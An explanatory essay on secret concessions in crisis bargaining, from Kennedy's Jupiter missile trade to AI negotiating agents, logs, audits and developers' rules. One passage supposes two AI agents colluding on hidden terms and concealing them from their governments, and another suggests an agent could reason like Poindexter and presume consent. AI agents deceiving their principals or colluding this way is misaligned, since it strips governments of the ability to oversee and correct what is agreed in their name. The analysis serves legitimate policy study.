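# Secret concessions in crisis bargaining and whether AI agents could make them

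## The 1962 missile trade and the logic of crisis bargaining

Crisis bargaining is negotiation in which either side can turn to force, or to some other harmful conflict, if they fail to agree. Each side usually faces audiences, such as voters, allies and future opponents, who are outside the negotiation and can reward or punish that side for what it concedes. A leader who has to give something up to reach a settlement may therefore want to hide it. A concession is secret if both sides know about it but at least one audience does not.

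The best-known example of a secret concession comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union publicly agreed to remove its missiles in return for an American pledge not to invade the island, but President John F. Kennedy also privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. The Americans who arranged the deal refused to exchange anything in writing about this promise and denied the bargain for decades. Companies and governments are starting to use AI systems in negotiations, and the operator of an AI system can store every message it sends. Whether such a system could make a concession like Kennedy's depends on what that concession required.

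### The trade, step by step

The missiles in Turkey were Jupiters, nuclear-armed weapons of intermediate range. President Eisenhower's administration agreed in October 1959 to station fifteen of them there. Using newly declassified minutes and cables, Bernstein (1980), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that Kennedy's administration installed them in late 1961. They became operational in March 1962 according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, or in about July according to Bernstein. The missiles took hours to fire, they were inaccurate, and a sniper's bullet could disable one. That made them useful only for striking first, which is why Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought them provocative.

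Bernstein found no order from Kennedy before the crisis to remove the Jupiters, although several American officials later said he had already decided to do so, which would mean he gave nothing up in the trade. A presidential directive of 23 August 1962 only asked the Defense Department what it could do to get the missiles out of Turkey, and the department seems to have done nothing about it in the following seven weeks.

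By late October the Soviet Union had 42 medium-range missiles in Cuba, about a third of its strategic arsenal on Bernstein's figures, and the US Navy was blockading the island. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy implying that he would withdraw the missiles if the US pledged not to invade Cuba. In a public message the next morning, he also demanded the removal of the Jupiters from Turkey. Later that day Kennedy's advisers learned that a missile had brought down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba, killing the pilot. The White House answered Khrushchev's demand with a statement that refused to link Cuba to European security. Newspapers widely read it as a rejection, though it left room for arms talks after the crisis.

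That evening, as the National Security Archive recounts, Kennedy sent Khrushchev a formal letter accepting the terms of 26 October, with no mention of Turkey. He also sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. Dobrynin reported the conversation to Moscow the same night, in *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962). When he asked about Turkey, Robert Kennedy replied that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. He said that withdrawing the bases would take four to five months and that the president could say nothing about it in public. Robert Kennedy asked for an answer by the next day.

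On 28 October Khrushchev announced over the radio that he had ordered the missiles in Cuba dismantled and sent home. How far the offer on Turkey influenced him is disputed. He also confirmed the arrangement in a private letter to Kennedy, which Robert Kennedy handed back. On 29 October the State Department told its ambassadors in Turkey and at NATO, the Western military alliance, that they could deny any "deal" over Turkey. McNamara repeated the denial to a congressional committee in 1963. The National Security Archive (2023) dates the start of dismantling in Turkey to 15 April 1963 and the removal of the last Jupiter missile to 24 April.

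The American side kept denying the trade until January 1989. At a conference in Moscow that month, Dobrynin prodded Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's former speechwriter, into admitting that the Jupiters had been part of the deal. The National Security Archive treats this as the first authoritative American admission. Sorensen had edited *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir of the crisis, and had cut the passage that made the deal explicit. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had disclosed the private assurance a year before the conference but still maintained that it was not a bargain.

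The evidence leaves some room for argument about how firm the promise was. In his memorandum dated 30 October, Robert Kennedy wrote that he had told Dobrynin there could be no quid pro quo, and that time and NATO would take care of the matter. Dobrynin's cable contains no such refusal. Bernstein, writing before the cable became available, called it a "hedged promise". Given the cable and Sorensen's admission, it is hard to see the episode as anything but an exchange, though it was an oral one that Kennedy could have disowned.

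Khrushchev's demand that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey was public from 27 October, but Kennedy kept his agreement to it secret. Sorensen recalled Kennedy's reasoning that Khrushchev would find it easier to retreat if he could tell his colleagues in the Presidium, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, that the missiles would be removed. Kennedy therefore wanted a small group in Moscow to know about the concession, while keeping it from the American public, Congress and the NATO allies, including Turkey.

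### Why Kennedy wanted secrecy

The Jupiters were in Turkey under a formal decision of NATO's council. According to Dobrynin, Robert Kennedy said that announcing their withdrawal now, on the president's authority alone, would damage the American position at the head of the alliance and "would seriously tear apart NATO". The president's advisers had worried about this all day. Bundy warned them against appearing to sell out an ally to serve American interests, and the president complained that, by making the demand public, the Soviets had removed any chance of talking to the Turks privately.

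Bernstein assessed how each ally would have reacted to a public trade, and his findings are more mixed than Robert Kennedy's warning. The trade would have alarmed the West German and British governments and probably the Dutch. Canada would have been delighted, and Italy, Belgium, Greece, Denmark and Norway would probably have been pleased. France's president, Charles de Gaulle, already believed that Washington would put its own interests first, and would have taken the trade as proof. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, would have trusted President Kennedy less but had nowhere else to turn for protection.

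Turkey was the hard case because its government had just sharply rejected the Soviet demand and valued the Jupiters as a visible sign of American commitment. The National Security Archive records that even in early 1963, when the United States was offering submarine patrols as a replacement, the Turkish defence minister worried that removing the missiles would weaken his country's confidence in its ally. The damage to the alliance would therefore have been real, but "tear apart" looks like an exaggeration.

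The cable does not record Robert Kennedy mentioning American politics to Dobrynin that night, but historians cite it as a motive for secrecy. The congressional elections were ten days away. Bernstein argues that the Republicans would have accused the president of selling out American and NATO interests, that his party might have suffered a sharp setback at the polls, and that embittered hawks in the Pentagon and the CIA would have tried to obstruct his later foreign policy. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) likewise gives both the president's political reputation and his leadership of NATO as motives. These arguments are partly guesses about a public trade that never happened. The one piece of direct evidence is Robert Kennedy's remark to Dobrynin, when he returned Khrushchev's letter, that such a document could do "irreparable harm" to his own political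 career if it ever surfaced.

Both sets of reasons concern what onlookers would do, not the military worth of the fifteen obsolete missiles, which Kennedy rated as slight. Almost everything the United States stood to lose by conceding was therefore exposure cost, meaning what a side loses if an audience learns of its concession.

### The bargaining range

Political scientists use a simple model, which James Fearon put in its standard form in 1995, to explain why two sides in a crisis should be able to settle. Two sides, D and S, dispute something worth 1 to whoever holds all of it. If they fight, D wins all of it with probability p and S with probability 1 − p. Fighting reduces D's payoff by c_D and S's by c_S, whoever wins.

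D can therefore expect p − c_D from a war, and will prefer any settlement that gives it a larger share than that. S can expect 1 − p − c_S. If D's share under a settlement is x, then S's share is 1 − x, and S prefers the settlement to war whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_S. Rearranged, that means x must be less than p + c_S. Putting the two conditions together, both sides prefer a settlement to war whenever

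p − c_D < x < p + c_S.

The settlements that both sides prefer to war form the bargaining range. In an even contest, with p = 0.5 and costs of 0.1 on each side, each side expects 0.4 from fighting. D will therefore accept anything above 0.4, and S will accept any deal that leaves D with less than 0.6. The width of this range, 0.2, equals the two sides' combined costs of fighting. If D were stronger, with p = 0.7, the range would move up to between 0.6 and 0.8 but would be no wider. Only the costs of war change the width, and the costs of a nuclear war are enormous.

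By this reasoning, the superpowers in 1962 had a wide range of settlements that both would prefer to war, and the puzzle is why they nearly failed to reach one. Fearon's general answer is that the two sides may misjudge each other's strength or resolve, because each has reason to bluff, or may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. But the basic model treats each side as a single actor whom nobody is watching. This simplification matters a good deal in Kennedy's case, because a president may expect to suffer personally for a settlement that is far better for the United States than war.

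Kennedy's remarks to his advisers on 27 October are consistent with this account. In minutes quoted by Bernstein, Kennedy asked how he could justify risking nuclear war over missiles in Turkey that had little military value. Nobody can put real numbers on p or on the costs, but his question suggests that he much preferred losing the Jupiters to going to war. It is much less clear whether he would also have accepted their public removal to avoid war. Bernstein could not establish what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had insisted on an open pledge.

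Part of this problem is usually called audience costs, which are the votes, support or reputation a leader loses by taking a public stand and then backing away from it. Audience costs make threats more credible, because a president who would suffer for backing down is less likely to be bluffing. But they also make retreat harder. Once the White House had publicly refused to link Cuba to European security, an open trade for the Jupiters would have looked like backing down. Exposure cost is a broader idea, because a concession can anger people even when the leader never promised not to make it. Turkey would have resented losing the Jupiters in a swap whatever Kennedy had said beforehand.

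### Where an AI agent could come in

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for someone else, including by negotiating. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe such agents as autonomous software that can perceive, reason and act in digital environments to pursue a person's goals. An agent's principal is the person or body it acts for, who may also instruct it. In a crisis, the principal would be a head of government or a ministry acting for one.

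An agent could take part in a negotiation in roughly three ways. It could advise a human negotiator by drafting terms or predicting replies. It could carry messages between the two sides without any power to change them. Or it could negotiate under delegated authority, making and accepting offers within limits its principal has set. People filled the first two roles in 1962. Secretary of State Dean Rusk suggested the oral message about Turkey, Robert Kennedy delivered it on the president's instructions, and Dobrynin passed it to Moscow. Neither Robert Kennedy nor Dobrynin could close the deal, which needed Khrushchev's agreement, so an agent with delegated authority would have more power than either man had.

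Governments already talk openly about using AI as an adviser. In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, a special envoy of the Russian president, said that AI helps in preparing for negotiations. He described asking a system to draft a diplomatic agreement and then asking how the draft could better reflect Russia's position, according to *Artificial Intelligence Helps Formulate the Russian Position in Diplomatic Negotiations*, by the news agency APN (2026).

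Delegation has gone furthest in commerce. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and an agent built on its Claude models. After a short interview with its owner, each agent traded real belongings with the other agents, advertising, haggling and closing sales without human approval. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic said that it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world, and that law and policy for agents who transact on people's behalf do not yet exist. In the follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of staff in six offices. They bargained well, but the market fell short, mainly because they knew too little about what their principals wanted. That weakness would matter far more in a crisis, where a principal may not know until the last evening what he is willing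 to give up.

People also seem reluctant to hand over control, even when doing so would benefit them. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 participants played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that each player valued differently. In one game an AI adviser suggested moves, in another the same model commented on the player's own proposals, and in a third it could act as a delegate and play on the player's behalf. Participants preferred the adviser to the delegate by 44% to 19%, yet groups earned significantly more only when they had access to the delegate, because players given advice tended to alter or ignore it. The players had no electorate or ally to answer to, so I expect a head of government would be even more reluctant to hand over control.

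In November 2026 the US government reported that President Trump and President Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions made by AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Such an agreement might still let an AI agent advise, carry messages or even haggle over terms, as long as a person made the final decision.

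A secret concession like Kennedy's has three requirements, no matter who negotiates it. The two sides need a deniable channel, which lets them communicate without either being able to prove to outsiders what was said. The side making the concession must be confident that the other will keep quiet about it. It must also be able to carry out its promise some time after the settlement, when onlookers are less likely to connect the two.

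## From whom a deal is hidden, and what logs and audits reveal

All three requirements depend on who must not find out. Nine American officials knew of Kennedy's promise at the time, according to *The Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023), a National Security Archive text republished by Portside. All nine belonged to the ExComm, Kennedy's group of advisers for the crisis, which spent much of 27 October arguing about a missile trade. *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987), an edition of the transcripts, lists seventeen participants. So eight people who had debated the trade did not know that the president had then made it. They included Vice President Lyndon Johnson, the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

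People further from the secret were told there was no deal. Italy also had Jupiter missiles, which Washington withdrew along with the Turkish ones, and in January 1963 its prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, suggested to both Kennedy and McNamara that there might have been a deal. Both denied it. Rusk and McNamara also denied it to Congress. Many people did not believe the denials but could not prove them false. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome that month and found that "almost everyone" he spoke to assumed there had been an agreement. Senator John Stennis was also convinced there had been a trade.

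The Soviet side kept the same deal from different people, among them Fidel Castro, whose island the settlement concerned.

### Authorised and unauthorised secrecy

A full description of a secret includes who keeps it, whom they keep it from, and who decided it should be secret. The last is easy to overlook. Robert Kennedy, for example, kept quiet about the trade because the president wanted it secret.

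Secrecy is authorised if the principal chose it or let the agent choose it, and the agent hides nothing relevant from the principal. It is unauthorised if the agent hides the deal, or an important part of it, from the principal. A principal-transparent agent can therefore keep authorised secrets. For example, it could have carried Kennedy's message to Dobrynin and refused to discuss it with anyone else.

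Voters are a president's principals, and he is their agent, only in a loose sense, because they cannot instruct him in the middle of a negotiation. They can only reward or punish him later, which makes them an audience when he hides a trade from them. Congress is a harder case, because it can pass laws on what the president must report. Where such a law applies to an agreement, the president has no authority to conceal it, and an agent has no authority to help him do so.

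Robert Kennedy is the simple case of an envoy under orders, yet President Kennedy had no independent way of knowing what his brother had told Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy's memorandum, unlike Dobrynin's cable, records a refusal of any quid pro quo. Rusk, who received the memorandum, already knew about the promise, so Robert Kennedy may have written it that way only for the official record. If the envoy had been an AI agent and all its messages had been logged, a president who doubted its account could have checked the log.

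An envoy can exceed his orders without hiding anything. In July 1982 Paul Nitze, a veteran of the ExComm meetings, was negotiating with the Soviet diplomat Yuli Kvitsinsky over medium-range missiles in Europe. On a walk in the mountains near Geneva, they worked out a package that went beyond their instructions. Each reported it to his government, and both governments rejected it. Nitze had shown Moscow what an American negotiator thought acceptable, which may have done some harm, but Washington was still free to refuse the package.

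An envoy who exceeds his orders does worse if he also hides it. Admiral John Poindexter, President Reagan's national security adviser, told Congress in 1987 that he had approved sending profits from secret arms sales to Iran to rebels in Nicaragua. He said he had deliberately not told Reagan, so that the president could deny knowing, and was confident that Reagan would have approved. By the definition above, this was unauthorised secrecy, even if his motive was loyal. If presumed consent counted as consent, almost any concealment would count as authorised. An AI agent could reason the same way Poindexter did.

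Suppose two AI agents are negotiating an end to a naval standoff. One agrees to thin out the patrols it schedules, the other agrees to stop reporting certain ship movements, and both show their governments only the public terms. Researchers would call this collusion. Neither government chose the secrecy or had a chance to weigh the consequences of exposure. Such a deal also could not commit a government to act, as Kennedy's did, because a government cannot carry out a promise it has never heard of, so the agents could trade only what they themselves control.

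These cases suggest testing a deal by asking whether it would survive if the principal could read everything the agent had said and done. Kennedy's deal would have survived, but the two naval agents' deal depends on their principals not reading the record.

### Five arrangements for an agent's log

How much anyone can learn about an agent's deal depends on what record exists and who can open it. There are five basic arrangements:

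- No log: nobody keeps a record of the agent's messages, actions or reasoning after the exchange ends.
- A sealed log: a complete record exists, but nobody may read it before a set date or event.
- A log for a confidential auditor: someone other than the agent and its principal may read the record, and has a duty not to pass on its contents.
- A log open to the principal: the principal may read the whole record at any time, and outsiders may not.
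- A public log: anyone may read the record, at once or after a short fixed delay.

| Arrangement | Who can read it | When | Who can compel its release | What the other side can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No log | Nobody | Never | Nobody, though a court can order an operator to start keeping records | Almost nothing, since it cannot rule out a hidden copy |
| Sealed log | Nobody at first, then whoever the terms of the seal name | After the set date or event | Courts, legislators or a later government with power over the holder | That nobody has altered the log, once it opens, but not that nobody has read it |
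| Confidential auditor | The auditor | During the talks or afterwards, as the terms provide | Anyone with legal power over the auditor or the operator | The auditor's identity and terms, and more if both sides appoint the auditor |
| Open to the principal | The principal and any staff with access | At any time | Courts, legislators or the principal's successor | Very little |
| Public log | Everyone | At once or after the delay | Nobody needs to | The messages, by comparing them with its own copy, but not whether the reasoning is complete |

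Fairly ordinary cryptography can protect a sealed log against tampering. The operator computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record, and gives it to the other side on the day of the deal. When the seal ends, the other side can compute the hash again and check that the two match. No similar method proves that nobody made an unsealed copy in the meantime.

A government can combine several of these arrangements, for instance by reading its agent's log and also giving an auditor access. The other side keeps its own records too, so a deal's secrecy depends on whichever log is more open. The Americans gave the Soviets nothing in writing about Turkey, but Dobrynin recorded the promise in a cable. If one government's agent publishes its messages, it makes little difference that the other's agent keeps none.

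When an agent's reasoning is disclosed can affect the terms of a deal as well as the embarrassment it causes. In the earlier example of an even contest, side D would settle for any share above 0.4. If side S could read the reasoning of D's agent during the talks, it would learn that figure and offer 0.41. D would lose nearly all the benefit of settling, before any audience had heard of a concession. Someone reading the same log five years later would learn what D gave up, but the terms could no longer change. So even a principal with nothing to hide from voters has good reason to keep its agent's reasoning secret until the talks are over.

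It is hard to guarantee that no log exists. In November 1986 Poindexter and his aide Oliver North deleted thousands of messages from the White House email system, and investigators recovered many of them from backup tapes. Operators of AI systems may also lose control over deletion. In May 2025 a federal court hearing a copyright suit by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, and the order stayed in force for several months. A government that ran a model on its own machines would not depend on a company's servers, but it would still have to trust its technicians and their backups.

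If a log is open to the officeholder an AI agent serves, the next officeholder can read it too. Kennedy hid the missile trade from Johnson, who became president thirteen months after the crisis. If an AI agent had handled the trade and kept a log open to the president, Johnson would have inherited that log. The missiles had left Turkey by then, but a successor from the other party could gain a lot by publishing such a record.

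### The White House tapes

Kennedy kept something close to a sealed log. In the summer of 1962 he had microphones installed in the Cabinet Room and the Oval Office, and most of the people he recorded did not know. The tapes of 27 October contain hours of argument about Turkey. On them, Kennedy says that to any rational man Khrushchev's proposal "will look like a very fair trade". George Ball, the undersecretary of state, warned against even raising the matter with the Turks, because they would take it to NATO and "this thing would be all over Western Europe".

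That tape would have hurt Kennedy badly if it had leaked in November 1962, but it did not. The public learned that the recordings existed only in 1973, when the Kennedy Library acknowledged its collection after President Nixon's taping system was discovered. Bundy and Blight published their transcripts of the day's meetings in the winter of 1987–88, twenty-five years after the crisis, with gaps where government reviewers had removed classified material. Bundy, who transcribed the tapes himself, still thought Kennedy's decision to record was "questionable".

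The tapes are good evidence that a president can record a damaging conversation and keep it secret for decades. They are weaker evidence about the deal itself, because Kennedy settled the message to Dobrynin with a smaller group in the Oval Office that evening, and no recording of that meeting has come to light. Dobrynin's cable does set out the promise, but Western historians could not read it until the 1990s. At least one full written record of the trade therefore existed from the first night without exposing it.

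Who controlled the tapes explains much of this. Few people knew about Kennedy's, his family controlled them for years after his death, and no court had a reason to ask for them. Nixon's tapes were similar records, but prosecutors learned of them while investigating him. The Supreme Court ordered him to surrender them in July 1974, and he resigned sixteen days later.

AI logs would be harder to guard than the 1962 recordings in some respects. Bundy had to replay muffled speech repeatedly, and parts of his transcript read "words unclear". An agent's messages are already text, so they are easy to copy, and anyone with access can search years of them for "Turkey" in seconds. If the log includes the agent's reasoning, it may also include the kind of information Kennedy told nobody, such as what he would have done if Khrushchev had refused.

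Records can also be lost or kept secret. Rusk's notes of his telephone conversations during the crisis have not survived, according to Portside. Many other documents on the Jupiters remain classified, and around 2001 officials removed many from the State Department's archival files and reclassified them.

### Legal duties to record and report

A government cannot always choose its logging arrangement freely. The most detailed rules on AI logs are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Article 12 requires makers of "high-risk" systems to build them to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Other articles require makers and users to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Regulators can demand the logs from makers but must protect confidential information. In this report's terms, these are logs for a confidential auditor with legal powers. The duties were due to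 apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for most uses, to December 2027 at the latest.

The EU AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems probably would not apply to an AI crisis negotiator, so a European government could run one without keeping a log and not break the Act. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. That exclusion might not cover a system that a foreign ministry uses for both crisis talks and routine trade work. But the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as policing, border control, hiring and the courts, and does not include diplomacy.

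The U.S. Federal Records Act requires the head of each federal agency to make and preserve records that adequately document the agency's decisions and essential transactions. The legal definition of a record covers recorded information in any form, so an AI agent's log can qualify. In 1993, in a case that grew out of the Iran-Contra emails, a federal appeals court ruled that agencies could not print messages and discard the electronic versions, because the printouts could omit details such as who had received them. By the same logic, a one-page summary might not adequately replace the full record of an agent's exchange with a foreign government, though nobody seems to have tested this in court.

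A government may have to keep a record without having to publish it. American freedom of information law exempts properly classified material on defence and foreign policy. Such material is normally declassified automatically after 25 years, but exceptions can last much longer. The Presidential Records Act of 1978, which covers the president and his closest staff, lets a departing president restrict access to certain papers, including classified foreign policy material, for up to twelve years, although courts and congressional committees can still seek access. Neither law existed when Kennedy was president. A president who follows them today would leave something like a sealed log that might be opened early.

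The Case-Zablocki Act is the law that bears most directly on secret concessions. Congress passed it in 1972 after discovering that presidents had made secret agreements with foreign governments, and strengthened it in 2022. Every month, the secretary of state must now send the leaders of both houses and the two foreign affairs committees a list of the international agreements the government has concluded and the texts of those that have taken effect. Side letters count as part of the text. The Act now also covers non-binding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy, except those made under the authorities of the military or the intelligence agencies. The State Department must publish the texts within 120 days unless they are classified.

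Even if this law had been in force in 1962, Kennedy might well not have had to report his promise, because of how he made it. If the promise had counted as an agreement, congressional leaders of both parties would have heard about it within weeks, long before the last Jupiter left Turkey in April 1963. State Department regulations treat some oral arrangements as international agreements and require officials to put them in writing, but the two governments must also intend to be bound. Robert Kennedy's insistence that there was no quid pro quo suggests that they did not. The promise might not have counted as a non-binding instrument either, because the word "instrument" suggests a document, and he had handed Khrushchev's letter back.

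An AI agent would find it harder to use that loophole, because it would normally negotiate with the other side through written messages that record exact terms and times. A lawyer could still argue that the messages created no binding commitment, but could hardly claim that there was no document.

### Briefing a few legislators

Democracies can already check secret decisions without publishing them, by briefing a few legislators. American law normally requires the president to report covert actions (secret operations meant to influence events abroad) to the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress. In extraordinary circumstances he may limit the report to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each house, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. He must give written reasons for the restriction and review it within 180 days.

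The arrangement resembles a confidential audit of an agent's log. The people briefed come from both parties, and the president cannot choose only his friends. Classification rules forbid those briefed to repeat what they hear. The procedure does not cover ordinary diplomacy, so it would not have applied to Kennedy's promise. If it had, eight more people would have joined the nine who knew, nearly doubling the number, and some of them would have been Republicans, less than two weeks before an election.

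A confidential reader can also have very little power. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller came away from a briefing on a secret surveillance programme with serious doubts, but he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. He wrote his concerns by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney and put a copy in a sealed envelope in his committee's secure rooms. The programme continued, and the public learned of it from a newspaper in December 2005. A secret concession could survive an audit in the same way. To stop a bad bargain, an auditor needs somewhere to take an objection, and probably some expert help in understanding the log.

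### Developers' rules for agents that talk to other agents

AI companies publish their own rules for how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes a test for messages between agents, which is whether the human principals would approve of the message if they understood it fully. Claude should not follow or pass on messages designed to evade human oversight, and should report them to a person where possible. Anthropic also asks Claude not to deceive its principals or join other AI systems, including copies of itself, in unsafe behaviour.

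This test is close to the distinction between authorised and unauthorised secrecy. Robert Kennedy's message to Dobrynin would pass because the president had approved it, while the two naval agents' hidden terms would fail. The test also allows confidentiality, and under the constitution Claude may decline to share information with people it is not working for. The constitution is much stricter about lying, which would be a problem if anyone asked an agent the question that Fanfani put to Kennedy.

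OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, addresses the same problem by ranking who may give instructions. OpenAI and the developers who build on its models outrank ordinary users, and text from a tool or a third party has no authority by default. An offer from a foreign government's agent would normally arrive that way, so the model should treat it as information rather than an order. As with Claude, a model may refuse to reveal confidential instructions but should not lie about them.

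Neither company wrote these rules with crisis diplomacy in mind, and a published rule is only a statement of the company's aim. Somebody would have to read what an agent wrote in a particular negotiation to find out whether it followed the rule.

### What outside evaluators may read and publish

Since October 2026 both companies have begun to let outside evaluators study how the companies train, test and monitor their models. Although nobody has asked these evaluators to audit a government's negotiations, their contracts are the most detailed recent examples of confidential auditing in AI and settle the questions that any audit of a negotiating agent would raise.

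Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It has therefore given "employee-like" access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR staff have company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment team, as the Chinese technology site IT Home reported in *Responding to AI Risks, Anthropic Opens Employee-Like Access to an Outside AI Watchdog* (2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, and pays METR nothing for the work.

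METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up any right to block them. The company can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged communications and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the cuts and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed material. Sizov (2026), in *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood*, quotes these terms from Anthropic's announcement.

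OpenAI's arrangements are tighter, with each assessor given its own task and access to match. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including records of what the model did and what the company's monitors flagged. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, which might in principle expose things that an agent never wrote down.

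Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most specific terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff may use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning the models write before answering. The staff may also read a selection of internal tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must approve the staff and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information from the report. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which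 has some authority, whereas Rockefeller had no body with authority that could read his whole finding.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four subjects for study, including whether the reasoning behind a model's attempt to undermine its developers would be detectable. The value of any log of an AI agent's reasoning depends on the answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

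In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-level" access, but critics do not think the pilot provides it. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall well short of the pledge, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

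If a government's negotiating agent came under terms like these, the rule about employees' conversations would give officials another reason to settle delicate matters by talking in person, as the Kennedy brothers did, and to keep them away from an agent whose every message the auditor could read. The right to describe redactions would cause a different problem. If METR found a secret concession in a government customer's data, Anthropic could make METR cut the passage, but METR could still announce that it had cut something and that its conclusions depended on the missing material. Readers of a safety report should want that disclosure, but in a crisis, reporters and rival politicians would learn from it where to look.

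An auditor's conclusions can also reveal most of what the evidence would. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report was less definite, giving a central estimate of just under two and describing a higher figure as plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators and suggested publicly that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the review, and that METR could disclose whether the company had done so. Readers therefore learned how the private account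 differed from the public one without seeing the underlying data.

An auditor of a company's risk report can usefully disclose that the report left something out while keeping the underlying documents confidential. An auditor who treated the 1962 settlement of the Cuban missile crisis the same way could have revealed the secret by reporting that the public terms left out an American concession, even while keeping every document confidential. To protect a secret concession, an auditor would have to keep the conclusions confidential as well as the log, at least until the government had carried out its promise.

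## Deniable channels

Even if every auditor keeps quiet, the government on the other side of a deal knows what it was offered and may one day want to prove it. A deniable channel is meant to make that harder by leaving no letter, recording, signed message or other direct evidence of the secret concession. But outsiders can still infer a deal from circumstances, for example if one side suddenly backed down and the other dismantled some missiles a few months later. A deal is fully deniable only if outsiders have no direct evidence of it and cannot confidently infer it.

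### The letter Robert Kennedy handed back

Robert Kennedy made the offer to remove the missiles from Turkey orally on 27 October 1962, alone with Dobrynin in his office at the Justice Department. According to Rusk's memoir, excerpted by the National Security Archive, Rusk telephoned during the meeting to stress that Kennedy should pass the offer on only as information and not as a public pledge. Kennedy replied that he had already told Dobrynin. With no document and no third person in the room, either man could later have described the conversation however he liked.

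The next day Khrushchev put the promise in writing in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962). He accepted that the president could not discuss the Turkish bases publicly and agreed to keep the subject between Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin. He noted that he had left Turkey out of the message he was publishing that day, but added that his proposals in it "took into account the fact that you had agreed to resolve" the matter of the bases. This tied the two withdrawals together, the link the Americans wanted to be able to deny.

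Dobrynin delivered the letter, unsigned, on 29 October. Robert Kennedy kept it overnight, consulted Rusk and Llewellyn Thompson, the president's adviser on Soviet affairs, and brought it back the following afternoon. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, reported that Robert Kennedy confirmed the "understanding" but would not put it into even the most confidential letters, because nobody knew "where and when such letters can surface". Robert Kennedy offered his word instead, and cited as a precedent that the president had kept an oral promise to withdraw some American troops from Thailand. Dobrynin asked again whether the president really confirmed the understanding, and Robert Kennedy said yes. Dobrynin then took the letter back without waiting for instructions, reasoning that a refusal would only weaken the confirmation.

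The Soviet government still had a copy of the letter, and in the spring of 1992 the journal *Problems of Communism* printed a translation supplied by the Russian embassy. If the White House had answered the letter, or had kept it without objecting, Moscow could have pointed to American acceptance of its terms. Because Robert Kennedy returned it on 30 October, Moscow could publish only its own claim about what the Americans had promised, and Washington could call that claim false.

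### Two records of the same conversation

Both men wrote accounts of the 27 October meeting for their own governments. Dobrynin cabled his to Moscow that night. Robert Kennedy's *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962) is dated 30 October, the day he handed the letter back.

| | Dobrynin's cable | Robert Kennedy's memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised Turkey | Dobrynin | Dobrynin |
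| The American answer | The president saw no insurmountable difficulty and was ready to reach agreement with Khrushchev | There could be "no quid pro quo" |
| NATO | Announcing a withdrawal now would damage the alliance | NATO would have to decide, and could not do so under Soviet threat |
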